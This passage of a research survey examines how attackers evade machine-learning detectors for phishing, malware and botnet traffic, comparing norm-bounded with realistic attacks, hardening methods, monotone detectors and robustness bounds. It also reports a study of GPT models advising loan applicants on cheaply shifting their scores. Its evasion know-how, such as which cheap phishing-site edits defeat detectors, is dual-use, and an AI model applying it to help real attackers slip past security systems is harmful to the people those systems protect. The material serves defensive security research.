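These theorems assume that people find and make the best available change. Apruzzese and colleagues checked a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or attackers who computed gradients. When asked in their presentation whether real attackers compute gradients, they answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." In their study of a commercial phishing detector, described in the first section, most of the pages that made the detector uncertain were unlike anything in its training data.

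*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real network intruders using gradient attacks. An incident database can't settle whether they do, since a successful attacker may leave no sign of the method. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could instead try random changes and keep the best. A defender therefore can't dismiss a weakness just because researchers found it with a gradient, although a random search may take more attempts and so cost the attacker more.

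Researchers usually measure an attacker's cost in queries, which leaves out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so ranking teams by speed would have given a very different result. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want cost estimates to include human effort and to cover the whole system. Facebook's spam defense, for example, has several layers, and the first ones block attackers who send many queries, so an attack that is easy against one model may be hard against the full system.

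Applicants may also misjudge costs and benefits. *Beyond Rational Illusion* uses findings from psychology to predict two kinds of failure. Someone who feels a cost twice as strongly as an equal gain treats a $100 point as if it cost $200. In the loan example, an applicant with a score of 50 would then give up instead of buying two points, so a threshold of 52 would exclude a good borrower, a failure called over-defense. Under-defense occurs when people change more than a rational person would, for instance because they overestimate a small chance of approval. In both cases, the institution may make the wrong prediction even if it knows the price exactly.

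People increasingly ask language models for advice, so Xie and colleagues compared such advice with the best response under the quadratic model, using conversion rates they chose themselves. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings: hiring, loans, law school, personal income and public assistance. Without seeing the decision rule, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised each person how to divide their effort. In the loan setting, one unit of effort raised income by 0.5 units but changed the number of credit lines by 2. If both features affect the score equally per unit, the best response puts four times as much effort into credit lines as into income.

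On average, the language models' advice raised scores and true qualifications about as much as the quadratic model predicted, and GPT-5 did better than the quadratic model in two settings. Individual advice differed more from the quadratic model, because the language models spread effort more evenly across features and varied their advice more from person to person. Their average advice was closer to the quadratic model when there were fewer features. The quadratic model may therefore predict the average effect of such advice better than it predicts what one person will do. But Xie and colleagues assumed that everyone follows the advice exactly, and they used the same hand-set cost rates throughout, so the study doesn't show that either prediction matches real applicants.

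Language models could also lower the price of manipulation, because they inexpensively supply some of the expertise that helped the teams in the phishing contest. Neither this comparison nor *T-LARA* measures how much the price would fall for an applicant or attacker. Prices that include hours of skilled work may already be too high, which is the more dangerous error for a defender because it leads them to underestimate what an attacker can change.

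### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test cost models on changes people have made, using records from before and after each change, such as successive versions of a phishing page or applications from the same people before and after a lender announces a new rule. For each original record, they would list the feasible changes that would have worked and use each cost model to predict which one the person chose. If a model with detailed prices predicted no better than a count of changed features, collecting prices would be wasted effort. The test records should be more recent than those used to set the prices, because prices change, and should include failed attempts and hours of work.

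Until such data exist, a defender can repeat an evaluation across the range of plausible prices. If the same defense performs best across the range, the exact prices don't affect the choice of defense. If the ranking changes, the prices that change it are worth measuring first.

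## Whether training against norm-bounded attacks protects against realistic ones

If training against norm-bounded attacks also stopped realistic ones, a defender could save computing time and would not need to collect prices for feature changes or list the feasible ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed both kinds of attack on Windows malware. PGD altered a list of features in 0.002 seconds, while an attack that edits the file and checks that it still works took 45 seconds.

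### When protection must carry over

If changing feature a costs $1 per unit and changing feature b costs $10 per unit, an attacker with $10 can move a by 10 units in either direction, move b by one, or split the money between them. On a graph centered on the original input, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, the changes the attacker can afford fill a diamond 20 units wide and 2 units tall.

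Now suppose the defender trains against l2 changes, which fill a circle. A circle of radius 10 contains the whole diamond, so a model that gives the right answer everywhere in the circle also gives it everywhere in the diamond. More generally, let A(x) be the set of feasible inputs within the attacker's budget. If the norm ball contains A(x), then

the maximum over x' in A(x) of loss(f(x'), y) ≤ the maximum over ‖x' − x‖ₚ ≤ ε of loss(f(x'), y)

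because the right-hand side covers every point on the left and possibly more. Feasibility rules can't break this inequality, since they only remove points from A(x). They often remove a lot: *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that no change to a real program can reach certain parts of a malware detector's feature space.

A circle of radius 1 still covers every affordable change to b alone, but only a tenth of the distance the attacker can afford to move a. Suppose a detector flags inputs with a score above 0, and the attacker's input scores 4. Each unit of change to a lowers the score by 1, and each unit of change to b lowers it by 3. Changes inside the circle lower the score by at most √(1² + 3²), about 3.16, so the detector still flags the input and passes the norm test. But the attacker can move a by 5 units for $5, which lowers the score to −1, and the detector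 no longer flags the input.

Widening the circle to radius 10 closes this gap, but the defender must also prepare for a 10-unit change to b, which would cost $100. Changes inside the circle could lower the score by as much as 31.6, while the attacker can afford to lower it by at most 10. Preparing for changes the attacker won't make can reduce accuracy, as Ehrenberg and colleagues found with opponents who wanted only certain errors.

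The containment argument also requires the model to be correct throughout the ball, but adversarial training only corrects the errors that its attack finds. Conversely, a model may withstand changes outside the ball if training teaches it to rely less on the features that attackers use. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether protection carries over in practice.

### PDF malware and conserved features

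*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested whether training against norm-bounded attacks protects against realistic ones, using four detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost examine a file's structure by recording whether particular chains of references between objects are present. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which examines content and metadata, such as how often certain keywords appear. One version uses the feature values themselves, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

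The researchers hardened the detectors against two attacks. The first changes the features directly to minimize the detector's score plus a penalty on the squared l2 size of the change. The second, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in the actual file, then runs the file in an isolated system to check that it is still malicious. After each round of attacks, they added the altered files or features to the training data and retrained the detector. They then ran EvadeML against every detector on 100 new malicious files. The table shows the share of files that EvadeML failed to disguise.

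| Detector | No hardening | Feature changes | Real file changes | Feature changes, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2% | 100% | 96% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100% | 100% | not needed | 100% |

Hardening against feature changes worked fully for PDFRate but left the structural detectors well behind those trained on real files.

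The last column shows the remedy Tong and colleagues proposed. A conserved feature is one that an attacker can't change on its own without breaking the attack, such as the chain of references leading to the malicious code that runs when someone opens the file. Tong and colleagues found eight conserved features among SL2013's 6,087. A standard statistical method also selected eight features, but only three of them were conserved. Such methods can favor features that attackers neglect but could easily fix, such as a missing author name.

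Forbidding the simulated attacker to change conserved features made both structural detectors more robust, even though it shrank the set of attacks in training. This is probably because training no longer included malware without the parts that make it work, so the detectors could keep using those parts as evidence. However, fixing a poorly chosen set of features can make a detector less robust. When the researchers fixed only the features involving JavaScript, Hidost withstood 53% of attacks, fewer than with no features fixed.

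Training against feature changes also reduced accuracy on ordinary files. Tong and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one. Hidost's AUC stayed above 99%, but the detector caught noticeably less malware when the researchers allowed false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless files. That loss matters for a detector that scans mostly harmless files. The numerical PDFRate's AUC fell slightly below 99%, compared with more than 99.99% after training on real file changes. Holding the conserved features fixed brought Hidost's AUC to about 99.8%.

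Training on real files had a different weakness. MalGAN, which only adds features, evaded most of the detectors hardened with EvadeML on every test file, but it never evaded those hardened against feature changes with conserved features fixed. EvadeML can also insert objects, so its search probably didn't produce the additions that MalGAN found. Training on one realistic attack therefore protects less well than training on everything a real attacker could do.

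### Text, botnets and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared unrealistic attacks, which take little compute, with realistic ones in three areas. For text, the unrealistic attack changes characters ("pKorly" for "poorly"), and the realistic one, TextFooler, swaps in synonyms. For botnet traffic, they trained on PGD attacks and tested with FENCE, a gradient attack that satisfies the constraints of network data. For Windows malware, they tested with AIMED, which edits program files and checks that they still work. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attacks.

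| Task | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic attacks | Hardened on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Containment predicts the botnet result, because PGD and FENCE had the same l2 limit of 12. None of PGD's altered records obeyed the rules of network traffic, but this did no harm. PGD training also reduced accuracy less than FENCE training did. On the Virut botnet, AUC fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD and to 71.9% with FENCE. However, the 100% figures cover only botnet traffic, and AUC doesn't depend on the detector's threshold, so neither measure shows how many legitimate connections the hardened detector would flag.

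In the malware test, the real edits lay far outside the region used for training. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the length of each change by the distance from the original file to the nearest harmless file that the model classified correctly. The average was 0.02 for the PGD changes used in training and 42.26 for AIMED's real edits, which is roughly 2,000 times as long. Training on an attack that obeyed known rules of the file format didn't help either, and left accuracy at 75.8%. Valid training examples are of little use if they are still far from the real edits. Increasing the number of training examples from 1,500 to 6,000 also didn't help.

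Hardening on AIMED raised accuracy on unaltered programs from 90.6% to 91.2%, and hardening on PGD left it unchanged. For the text models, accuracy on unaltered inputs fell by at most 4 percentage points. A spelling checker removed 87.4% of the successful character attacks but only 7.3% of the synonym attacks. Much of the training on character attacks therefore prepared the models for changes that a simple filter would catch.

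Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help when they move inputs in the same direction as realistic ones, by a similar distance and through the same features. This fits the malware failure, but it doesn't predict how much protection carries over. On the Neris botnet, protection was complete even though FENCE moved inputs about four times as far as PGD. On movie reviews, the realistic and unrealistic attacks matched just as closely in direction and more closely in distance, but protection was only partial. The shared feature may matter more than direction or distance, since both botnet attacks relied most on the number of bytes sent through port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses.

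### Loans, phishing and payments

Many newer tests on tabular data satisfy containment by design. The CAA attack, for example, is limited to valid records inside a norm ball. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used CAA with an l2 radius of 0.5 to compare five neural network designs for tabular data. Each cell shows robust accuracy after ordinary training, then after adversarial training.

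| Design | Botnet traffic | Loans | Phishing | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% → 95.3% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 8.9% → 56.7% | 45.9% → 65.1% |
| RLN | 94.1% → 97.1% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 10.8% → 56.2% | 60.9% → 66.6% |
| VIME | 40.8% → 94.0% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 49.5% → 69.8% | 50.3% → 52.1% |
| STG | 95.3% → 95.1% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 58.0% → 90.0% | 50.3% → 45.2% |
| TabNet | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 11.0% → 91.8% | 5.3% → 58.4% |

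TabTransformer and RLN gained the most consistently, and their accuracy on unaltered loan records also rose slightly. Training failed for some other designs. STG's accuracy on unaltered loan records fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, and TabNet's fell from 67.4% to zero. These figures count only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, so a model could score well by flagging almost everything.

Adding synthetic records to adversarial training often helped, but no method of generating them was best in every case. The simplest method, which combines half the features of one record with half the features of another from the same class, was best in 7 of 20 combinations of task and design.

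Adversarial training can stop protecting a model once an attack exceeds the norm bound. When the attack radius on the phishing data increased from 0.5 to 5, the accuracy of TabNet with adversarial training alone fell from 91.8% to 0%. The best version that also used synthetic records stayed above 40%.

Zeng and colleagues found similar benefits in FraudBench, where the training attack and the constrained test attack had the same l-infinity radius of 0.1. They measured PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model ranks the rare bad cases near the top. For loans, adversarial training raised the score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, about what the undefended model scored without an attack (0.308). For online payments, the score rose only from 0.412 to 0.453, but preventing changes to fixed features had already stopped most attacks there.

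### Training on changes that attackers can make

Given such mixed results, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, argue that malware detectors should train on all feasible changes and no infeasible ones. They hardened a commercial antivirus product's model, which reads a report of what a program does when it runs. Their simulated attacker can add entries to the report and replace most kinds of entry, such as file names, but can't remove any. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attacker's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%.

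Defenders can train against realistic attacks without building a new program for every example. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimated that running every altered program would take about seven years on their equipment. They instead edited the reports in ways that matched feasible changes to the program, which took 45 hours. An attacker still has to produce a working program, so this shortcut favors the defender.

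But the condition "all feasible changes" is hard to meet. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Android malware detectors against attacks that insert pieces of code from harmless apps. A greedy attack chooses each piece by how much it lowers the detector's score. REPLICANT's own attack instead trains a program by trial and error to choose sequences of pieces. Both attacks could use the same pieces and had full access to the detector.

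| Attack used in training | Greedy attack succeeds | REPLICANT succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

REPLICANT probably gives better protection because it tries many more combinations while it learns. In the first month, however, training with REPLICANT lowered the detectors' average F1 score from 80.4 to 74.8, while greedy training lowered it only to 77.3. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Over three years, as apps changed and all the detectors got worse, the REPLICANT-trained ones did slightly better on average than the originals (29.5 against 26.7).

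The protection was narrow, however. In another test, McFadden and colleagues withheld half of the code pieces from training. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it could use only the pieces included in training, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them. Every altered app was realistic, so even a defender who trains on real edits can fail in the same way as one whose norm ball is too small, because the attacker can make changes that training did not cover.

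This weakens the case for training only on known edits. Training on a broad set of feature changes, like the one in the PDF study, may protect against attacks nobody has listed yet.

### How a weak test makes a defense look transferable

Testing with a weak attack can make it seem that protection has carried over when it hasn't. After greedy training, one of the Android detectors, a random forest, let through 7.8% of greedy attacks but 77.4% of REPLICANT's.

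Testing within a small radius can also make a model look more robust than it is. Without any defense, all five neural network designs in TabularBench kept at least 92% accuracy on Windows malware under attacks within a radius of 0.5, and the benchmark describes them as completely robust. The data came from the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, in which real edits moved files much further and reduced a random forest's accuracy to 76.3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models differ, but the TabularBench test can't establish that the neural networks would withstand those edits.

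For the same reason, the perfect botnet scores against FENCE need some caution. On similar botnet data, gradient attacks had no effect on one undefended network that a genetic search fooled every time. TabularBench includes that search, and four of its five designs kept 94% to 97% accuracy after adversarial training. Three of those four kept at least 94% even without it. The botnet result therefore seems to hold for small changes, but the best evidence for it covers only attackers who stay within the norm bound.

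### An experiment for a new domain

Tong and colleagues' design, in which researchers train on a simple attack and test with a realistic one, would work in other domains with a few additions:

1. Alter real objects in the ways that attackers could afford, and measure how many of the results fall inside the norm ball at each radius. This takes no training and may rule out a small radius immediately.
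2. Train several models on the same data: an ordinary one, norm-trained ones at several radii, one trained on realistic changes, and one without the changeable features. Set their thresholds so that all of them flag the same share of legitimate inputs.
3. Attack each finished model afresh with at least two realistic attacks, including one that played no part in training. Keep some types of edit out of training as well, and extend the search until the success rate stops rising.
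4. Repeat the test with attackers who know less. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, describe ten levels of knowledge, from full access to the model, its training data and the domain's rules down to having only similar data.

If a norm-trained model misses no more attacks than a model trained on realistic changes, at the same false-alarm rate, the defender can train with the norm and skip estimating how hard each feature is to change. If the norm-trained model does worse on known edits but better on the withheld ones, combining the two kinds of training is worth trying. If withheld edits get past every model, the defender will probably gain more from finding new edits quickly and retraining than from refining the limit on feature changes.

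## Whether the weakness lies in the features or in the model

If easy edits fool a detector, its owner can train a different model on the same features or look for features that are harder to change. New features may require new data and software, which the owner could avoid if a better model were enough. Allagan and colleagues, whose phishing study supplied several earlier examples, argue that a better model would not be enough.

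### Four phishing detectors with the same weakness

They trained four models on the 11,055 websites: logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees. All four did very well on unaltered sites, each with an AUC of at least 0.979.

The simulated phisher could only make features look more legitimate, at prices that reflected the time each edit takes:

| Kind of feature | Examples | One step | From −1 to +1 |
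|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Links on the page, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Registration and indexing | Length of the domain registration | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, web traffic | 4 | 8 |

Uniform-cost search then found the lowest-cost successful edits for 300 phishing sites that all four models had detected. The median minimal evasion cost was 2 for every model. Three features accounted for 82% to 96% of the edits, depending on the model. For one boosted-tree model, these were the page's links, its certificate and how it handles submitted forms.

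Allagan and colleagues also retrained the models on smaller sets of features. The ranges below cover the four models, and the median leaves out sites that the phisher couldn't disguise within a budget of 18.

| Features | Accuracy on unaltered sites | Median cost | Sites the phisher couldn't disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 92.7% to 96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| Eight, mostly infrastructure | 86.9% to 90.4% | 2 | 0% |
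| The same eight, with full infrastructure upgrades impossible | 86.9% to 90.4% | 2 | 0% for logistic regression, 17% to 19% for the others |
| Seven surface features | 86.2% to 87.1% | 1 | 0% |

Dropping 22 features reduced accuracy by 5 to 6 points without raising the median cost of an attack. The eight remaining features included the certificate, which a phisher can get for free within a day, and nearly every attack began by changing that feature.

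The exact cost assigned to each edit matters less than which edits have low costs. For one boosted-tree model with all 30 features, doubling the costs of surface edits doubled the median evasion cost to 4. Halving or doubling the costs of infrastructure edits had no effect, because phishers rarely needed them. When the researchers raised the cost of changing the certificate, the median rose to 3 with eight features but stayed at 2 with all 30, because the phisher had other low-cost edits.

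### Whether another model could do better

Allagan and colleagues conclude that the features and their prices set a ceiling on robustness that no choice of classifier can raise. Their proof starts from a particular classifier f. Let c_min be the price of the cheapest possible edit, and let α be the share of detected phishing sites that could evade f with a single edit at that price. Then

share of detected sites with a minimal evasion cost of at most c_min ≥ α

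This is true almost by definition, but α depends on f. A classifier that ignores every surface feature has an α of zero at the surface price, because no surface edit can affect its output. Similarly, the cheapest attack on the three-feature detector from the first section costs $5, but a detector that flags every input with c switched on would cost $10 to evade, using the same list of features at the same prices. The second detector might raise more false alarms, but the proposition doesn't rule it out.

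The proposition allows for a model that ignores an easily changed feature, since ignoring a feature is the same as removing it. But a model can also rely on such a feature less without ignoring it. For example, it could classify a site as legitimate only when several easily changed features all look legitimate. A phisher might then need several edits instead of one.

The study's results also suggest that the model matters. In the third row of the table, the phisher could disguise every site from logistic regression but not from the other three models, although the features and prices were the same. With all 30 features, the measured α was only 0.31, so the proposition doesn't explain why the median cost was 2.

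The researchers describe no robust training for any of the four models. All four share the weakness, but we don't know from these results whether a model trained against these edits would share it too. Relying less on features that are easy to change could reduce accuracy a lot, as masking the changeable ones did for the loan model in Kireev and colleagues' study.

### A limit that holds for every classifier

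Some attacks defeat every possible model. If a phisher's budget allows a site to be given exactly the same features as a legitimate one, any classifier receives the same input from both and must get one of them wrong. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the exact limit this places on accuracy. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty over the matched pairs.

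Suppose half of all inputs are malicious and only those inputs change. Pair each malicious input with a different benign one, choosing the pairs so that as many malicious inputs as possible can reach their partner's features within the budget. Let T be the share of pairs that remain out of reach. Then

lowest possible error of any classifier = (1 − T) / 2

If 40% of the pairs are within reach, T is 0.6, and every classifier makes errors on at least 20% of inputs under attack.

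For example, take five malicious sites and five benign ones. Malicious sites 1 and 3 can copy only benign site A, site 2 can copy A or B, and sites 4 and 5 can't copy any. At most two malicious sites can be paired with different benign sites they can copy, such as 1 with A and 2 with B, so every classifier makes at least two errors on the ten sites. A classifier that flags every site except the other three benign ones makes exactly two errors, which are false alarms on A and B. Counting the malicious sites that can copy a benign one would give three, which overstates the number of unavoidable errors.

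In the original theorem, the adversary can change inputs from both classes, and a pair is within reach if the adversary can turn both members into the same input. The theorem covers any rule about allowed changes, so it applies to feature-change budgets as well as norms. It also guarantees that some classifier achieves the limit.

Bhagoji and colleagues also solve a case where both classes' features follow bell curves, so one can calculate how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the model. Suppose one feature averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, while 100 weaker features average 0.3 and −0.3. All vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.3.

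| Classifier | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The best one for unaltered inputs | 0.02% | 17.3% |
| The best one under attack | 2.3% | 4.5% |

The first classifier combines a little evidence from each of the weak features, and the attacker can cancel all of that evidence. The second uses only the strong feature. No classifier can get its error below 4.5% under attack, so 4.5 points of the first classifier's error come from the features. A better model could remove the other 12.8 points, but it would make more errors on unaltered inputs.

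Bhagoji and colleagues found that robust classifiers trained on real images fell short of the theoretical limit. The gap grew with the attacker's budget and was especially large on CIFAR-10. This doesn't prove that a much better model is achievable, because the limit applies to a finite set of images, and a classifier that reaches it on those images might do badly on new ones. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the theory with explicit limits for attackers who must stay within a given distance of the original input.

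The same calculation would test the claim about phishing. For each phishing site, a program would list the legitimate sites whose features the phisher could copy exactly within an edit budget of 2, and then find the best pairing. The phisher could change at most two features within that budget, so the other 28 would already have to match. There may be far fewer such pairs than sites that evaded the four models with the same budget.

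### Spreading the weight across features

A model can be fragile because it relies heavily on a few features. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained linear classifiers to withstand the deletion of any K features from each input. If y is the right answer (+1 or −1), feature j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ toward it. The worst deletion sets the K features with the largest contributions to zero. With s as the sum of those contributions, the training loss is

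max{0, 1 − y(w·x) + s}

Suppose two classifiers each give an email a score of 6 for the correct label. The first gets 5 from one word and 1 from another, while the second gets 1 from each of six words. Deleting the word that contributes most leaves the first with a score of 1 and the second with 5.

Trying every set of K features would take too long, but s also equals the smallest possible value of

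K·z + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

where no vⱼ is negative and z + vⱼ is at least as large as feature j's contribution. For contributions of 3, 2 and 1 with K = 2, setting z = 2 and v₁ = 1 gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the sum of the two largest. Training can then choose z, the v values and the classifier's weights together by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem.

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on handwritten digits and two collections of spam, using very small training sets. As they deleted features, it made fewer errors than a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. On email from one researcher's own mailbox, the advantage lasted until they had deleted about 20 of the 185 words. Beyond that, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class. The tests deleted features at random, so they don't measure how well the method handles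 the worst-case deletions it is trained to handle. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, by Dekel and Shamir, uses linear programming for a similar problem and proves bounds on the error.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, developed a related defense for Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin has more than a million binary features, each recording whether a particular string, such as a permission or web address, appears in an app. A linear SVM adds up the weights of the strings that are present. An attacker who changes K features can lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. The defense, SecSVM, therefore caps every weight during training, which makes the model rely on many features.

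The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in SecSVM. To lower the score by 5, an attacker would need to change at least 2 features against the ordinary SVM and 10 against SecSVM. The researchers set each detector to flag 1% of harmless apps, then attacked both with full knowledge of the weights. The detection rate fell to 60% after 2 changed features for the ordinary SVM and after 15 for SecSVM. Without an attack, SecSVM caught only slightly less malware. Both detectors used the same features, so much of the ordinary SVM's weakness against small budgets came from the model.

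With larger budgets, the weakness lies in the features. Demontis and colleagues also tried an attack that imitates harmless apps. After many changes, the malware's features looked almost exactly like those of harmless apps, and the researchers conclude that no learning algorithm could separate the two. In the transport formula, T gets closer to zero as the budget grows.

Equal weights are also a good defense only if all features are about equally hard to change, because otherwise the attacker can concentrate on the easy ones. SecSVM can cap each feature's weight separately, so a defender could set lower caps for features that are easy to change, but the experiments used the same caps for every feature.

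### Android benchmarks that count changes

Android malware researchers still often limit how many features an attacker can change. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes a benchmark from a 2025 competition with budgets of 0, 25, 50 and 100 features. Entrants could flag no more than 1% of harmless apps. Even the smallest nonzero budget is larger than the 15 changes that cut SecSVM's detection rate to 60% in the original study. A separate track tests edits to real apps.

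Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues won with their own system, DeepTrust. It runs several neural networks in sequence, and a fixed condition at each stage determines whether that network classifies the app or passes it to the next. The team trained the networks differently so that a change that fools one is less likely to fool the others. They report a lead of up to 266% over the next-best entry under feature changes, though all entrants used the same type of features. This figure is relative, so it doesn't show how much malware still got through. The defense works partly by making it harder for an attack to improve step by step, and an attack designed for this sequence might do better.

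*DroidBreaker* (2026) plots attack success against the number of modified features for Drebin, SecSVM and other detectors. It also checks that the altered apps are usable by running samples of 50 alongside their originals for four minutes each.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, instead measure the budget in pieces of harmless code, with up to 100 added per app. One piece can add several features, so this budget is usually much larger than 100 features. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, all the malware that SecSVM had originally detected evaded it. Spreading the weights therefore raises the number of changes an attacker needs, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can keep adding code.

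### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Malware authors can usually add code more safely than they can remove it. A monotone detector's score never falls when a feature value rises, so an attacker who can only add features can't lower it. A linear detector is monotone when none of its weights is negative, which means that nothing in an app can count as evidence that it is harmless.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that a monotone classifier is robust if the attacker's edits can only raise the values of its features. It also proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. Robustness therefore depends on the features and the model together.

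In the same paper, the researchers chose 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to change without the source code and compared them with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. They then ran eight attacks on 200 detected malware files, allowing one minute for each attack.

| Model | AUC, 40 features | Withstood all attacks, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Withstood all attacks, EMBER |
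|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

Better features made every model more robust, as Allagan and colleagues would predict. But adversarial training on the EMBER features also raised robustness to about 95% without lowering AUC, so changing the model helped nearly as much as changing the features. Attacks were limited to one minute, so longer ones might have succeeded more often in either case.

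The monotone trees did poorly on EMBER because many of its features can fall when an attacker adds something. For example, EMBER records each byte's share of the file, and adding other bytes lowers it. The paper's ERDALT method learns combinations of features that known attacks can't lower. If an attacker can use the system calls CreateFile and CreateFileEx interchangeably, either count can fall, but their sum stays the same. A neural network with this method had an AUC of 93.0% and withstood 96.0% of the attacks. The method needs examples of attacks, so it may not protect against new ones.

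The main disadvantage of monotone detectors is lower accuracy. Herzog and colleagues measured this on 224,965 apps from Google Play, training on apps from 2021 and updating the detectors every month. The table shows F1 on unaltered apps over the 30 months ending in December 2024.

| Design | Ordinary version | Monotone version | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
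| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |

The strongest attack got at least 96% of detected malware past each ordinary version, but none past the monotone versions.

MalSets, the researchers' own design, had the smallest loss. Most detectors add up the evidence from all features, so harmless code can outweigh malicious code. If a malicious feature contributes 5 points and each harmless one contributes −1, six harmless features bring the total below zero. MalSets instead computes 200 signals from each feature and keeps the highest value of each signal across the app. Adding code can raise these values but never lower them. Only the last step, which combines the signals into a score, needs non-negative weights, so the model can learn the signals without that constraint.

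MalSets also uses every string in an app, while the other detectors use a fixed list of 10,000. Herzog and colleagues found that with the fixed list, for 32% of malware, some harmless app had all the same features and possibly more. An attacker with no limit on additions could add the missing features to the malware, and no detector limited to those 10,000 strings could then tell the two apart. With every string, the 32% fell to 3%. Richer features therefore make far more malware distinguishable in principle, but a model may still be unable to learn the difference, since 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year.

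The guarantee covers only added features, so a monotone detector still needs evidence that the attacker can't remove, such as the conserved features of malicious PDF files. Demontis and colleagues' attack on SecSVM tended to remove features rather than add them, and a monotone detector offers no guarantee against removals.

Phishing is harder still, because the phishers in Allagan and colleagues' study improve suspicious features instead of adding harmless ones. To be immune to such edits, a detector would have to stop treating a better certificate or older domain as a sign of legitimacy, and would lose most of the information in those features. A less drastic option is for the detector to require more evidence from features that take weeks to change, so that fewer phishers can evade it.

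## What can be guaranteed against a limited number of changes

A detector that withstands every attack its owner tries may still fail against another, as one of the hardened Android detectors did against REPLICANT. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that researchers broke six of the nine defenses accepted for a leading 2018 machine-learning conference months before it took place.

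A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that evades the model. A failed attack gives no bound, since the search may have missed a change that works. A certificate proves that no change within a stated limit alters the model's output on a given input, so it gives a lower bound.

Monotone detectors offer such a proof for edits that only add features. The methods below allow any change to a feature but limit how many features change. Researchers measure them by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate covering at least a given number of feature changes. Certified accuracy needs to be read alongside clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs, because a model can be robust without being accurate. A model that labels every CIFAR-10 image a truck gives the same answer after any change, but it is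 right only 10% of the time.

### Searching every case in a tree ensemble

Boosted trees and random forests are tree ensembles. Each tree compares features with thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all the trees. The thresholds divide each feature's range into a few intervals, and every value within an interval gives the same output, so there are finitely many cases to check.

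Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, search these cases with a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimization problem with linear formulas in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. A small version of it, adapted from their illustration, has one tree and two features, u and v:

- If u is below 1, the tree outputs −2.
- If u is at least 1 but below 2, it outputs 1.
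- If u is at least 2, it outputs −1 when v is below 1, and 2 otherwise.

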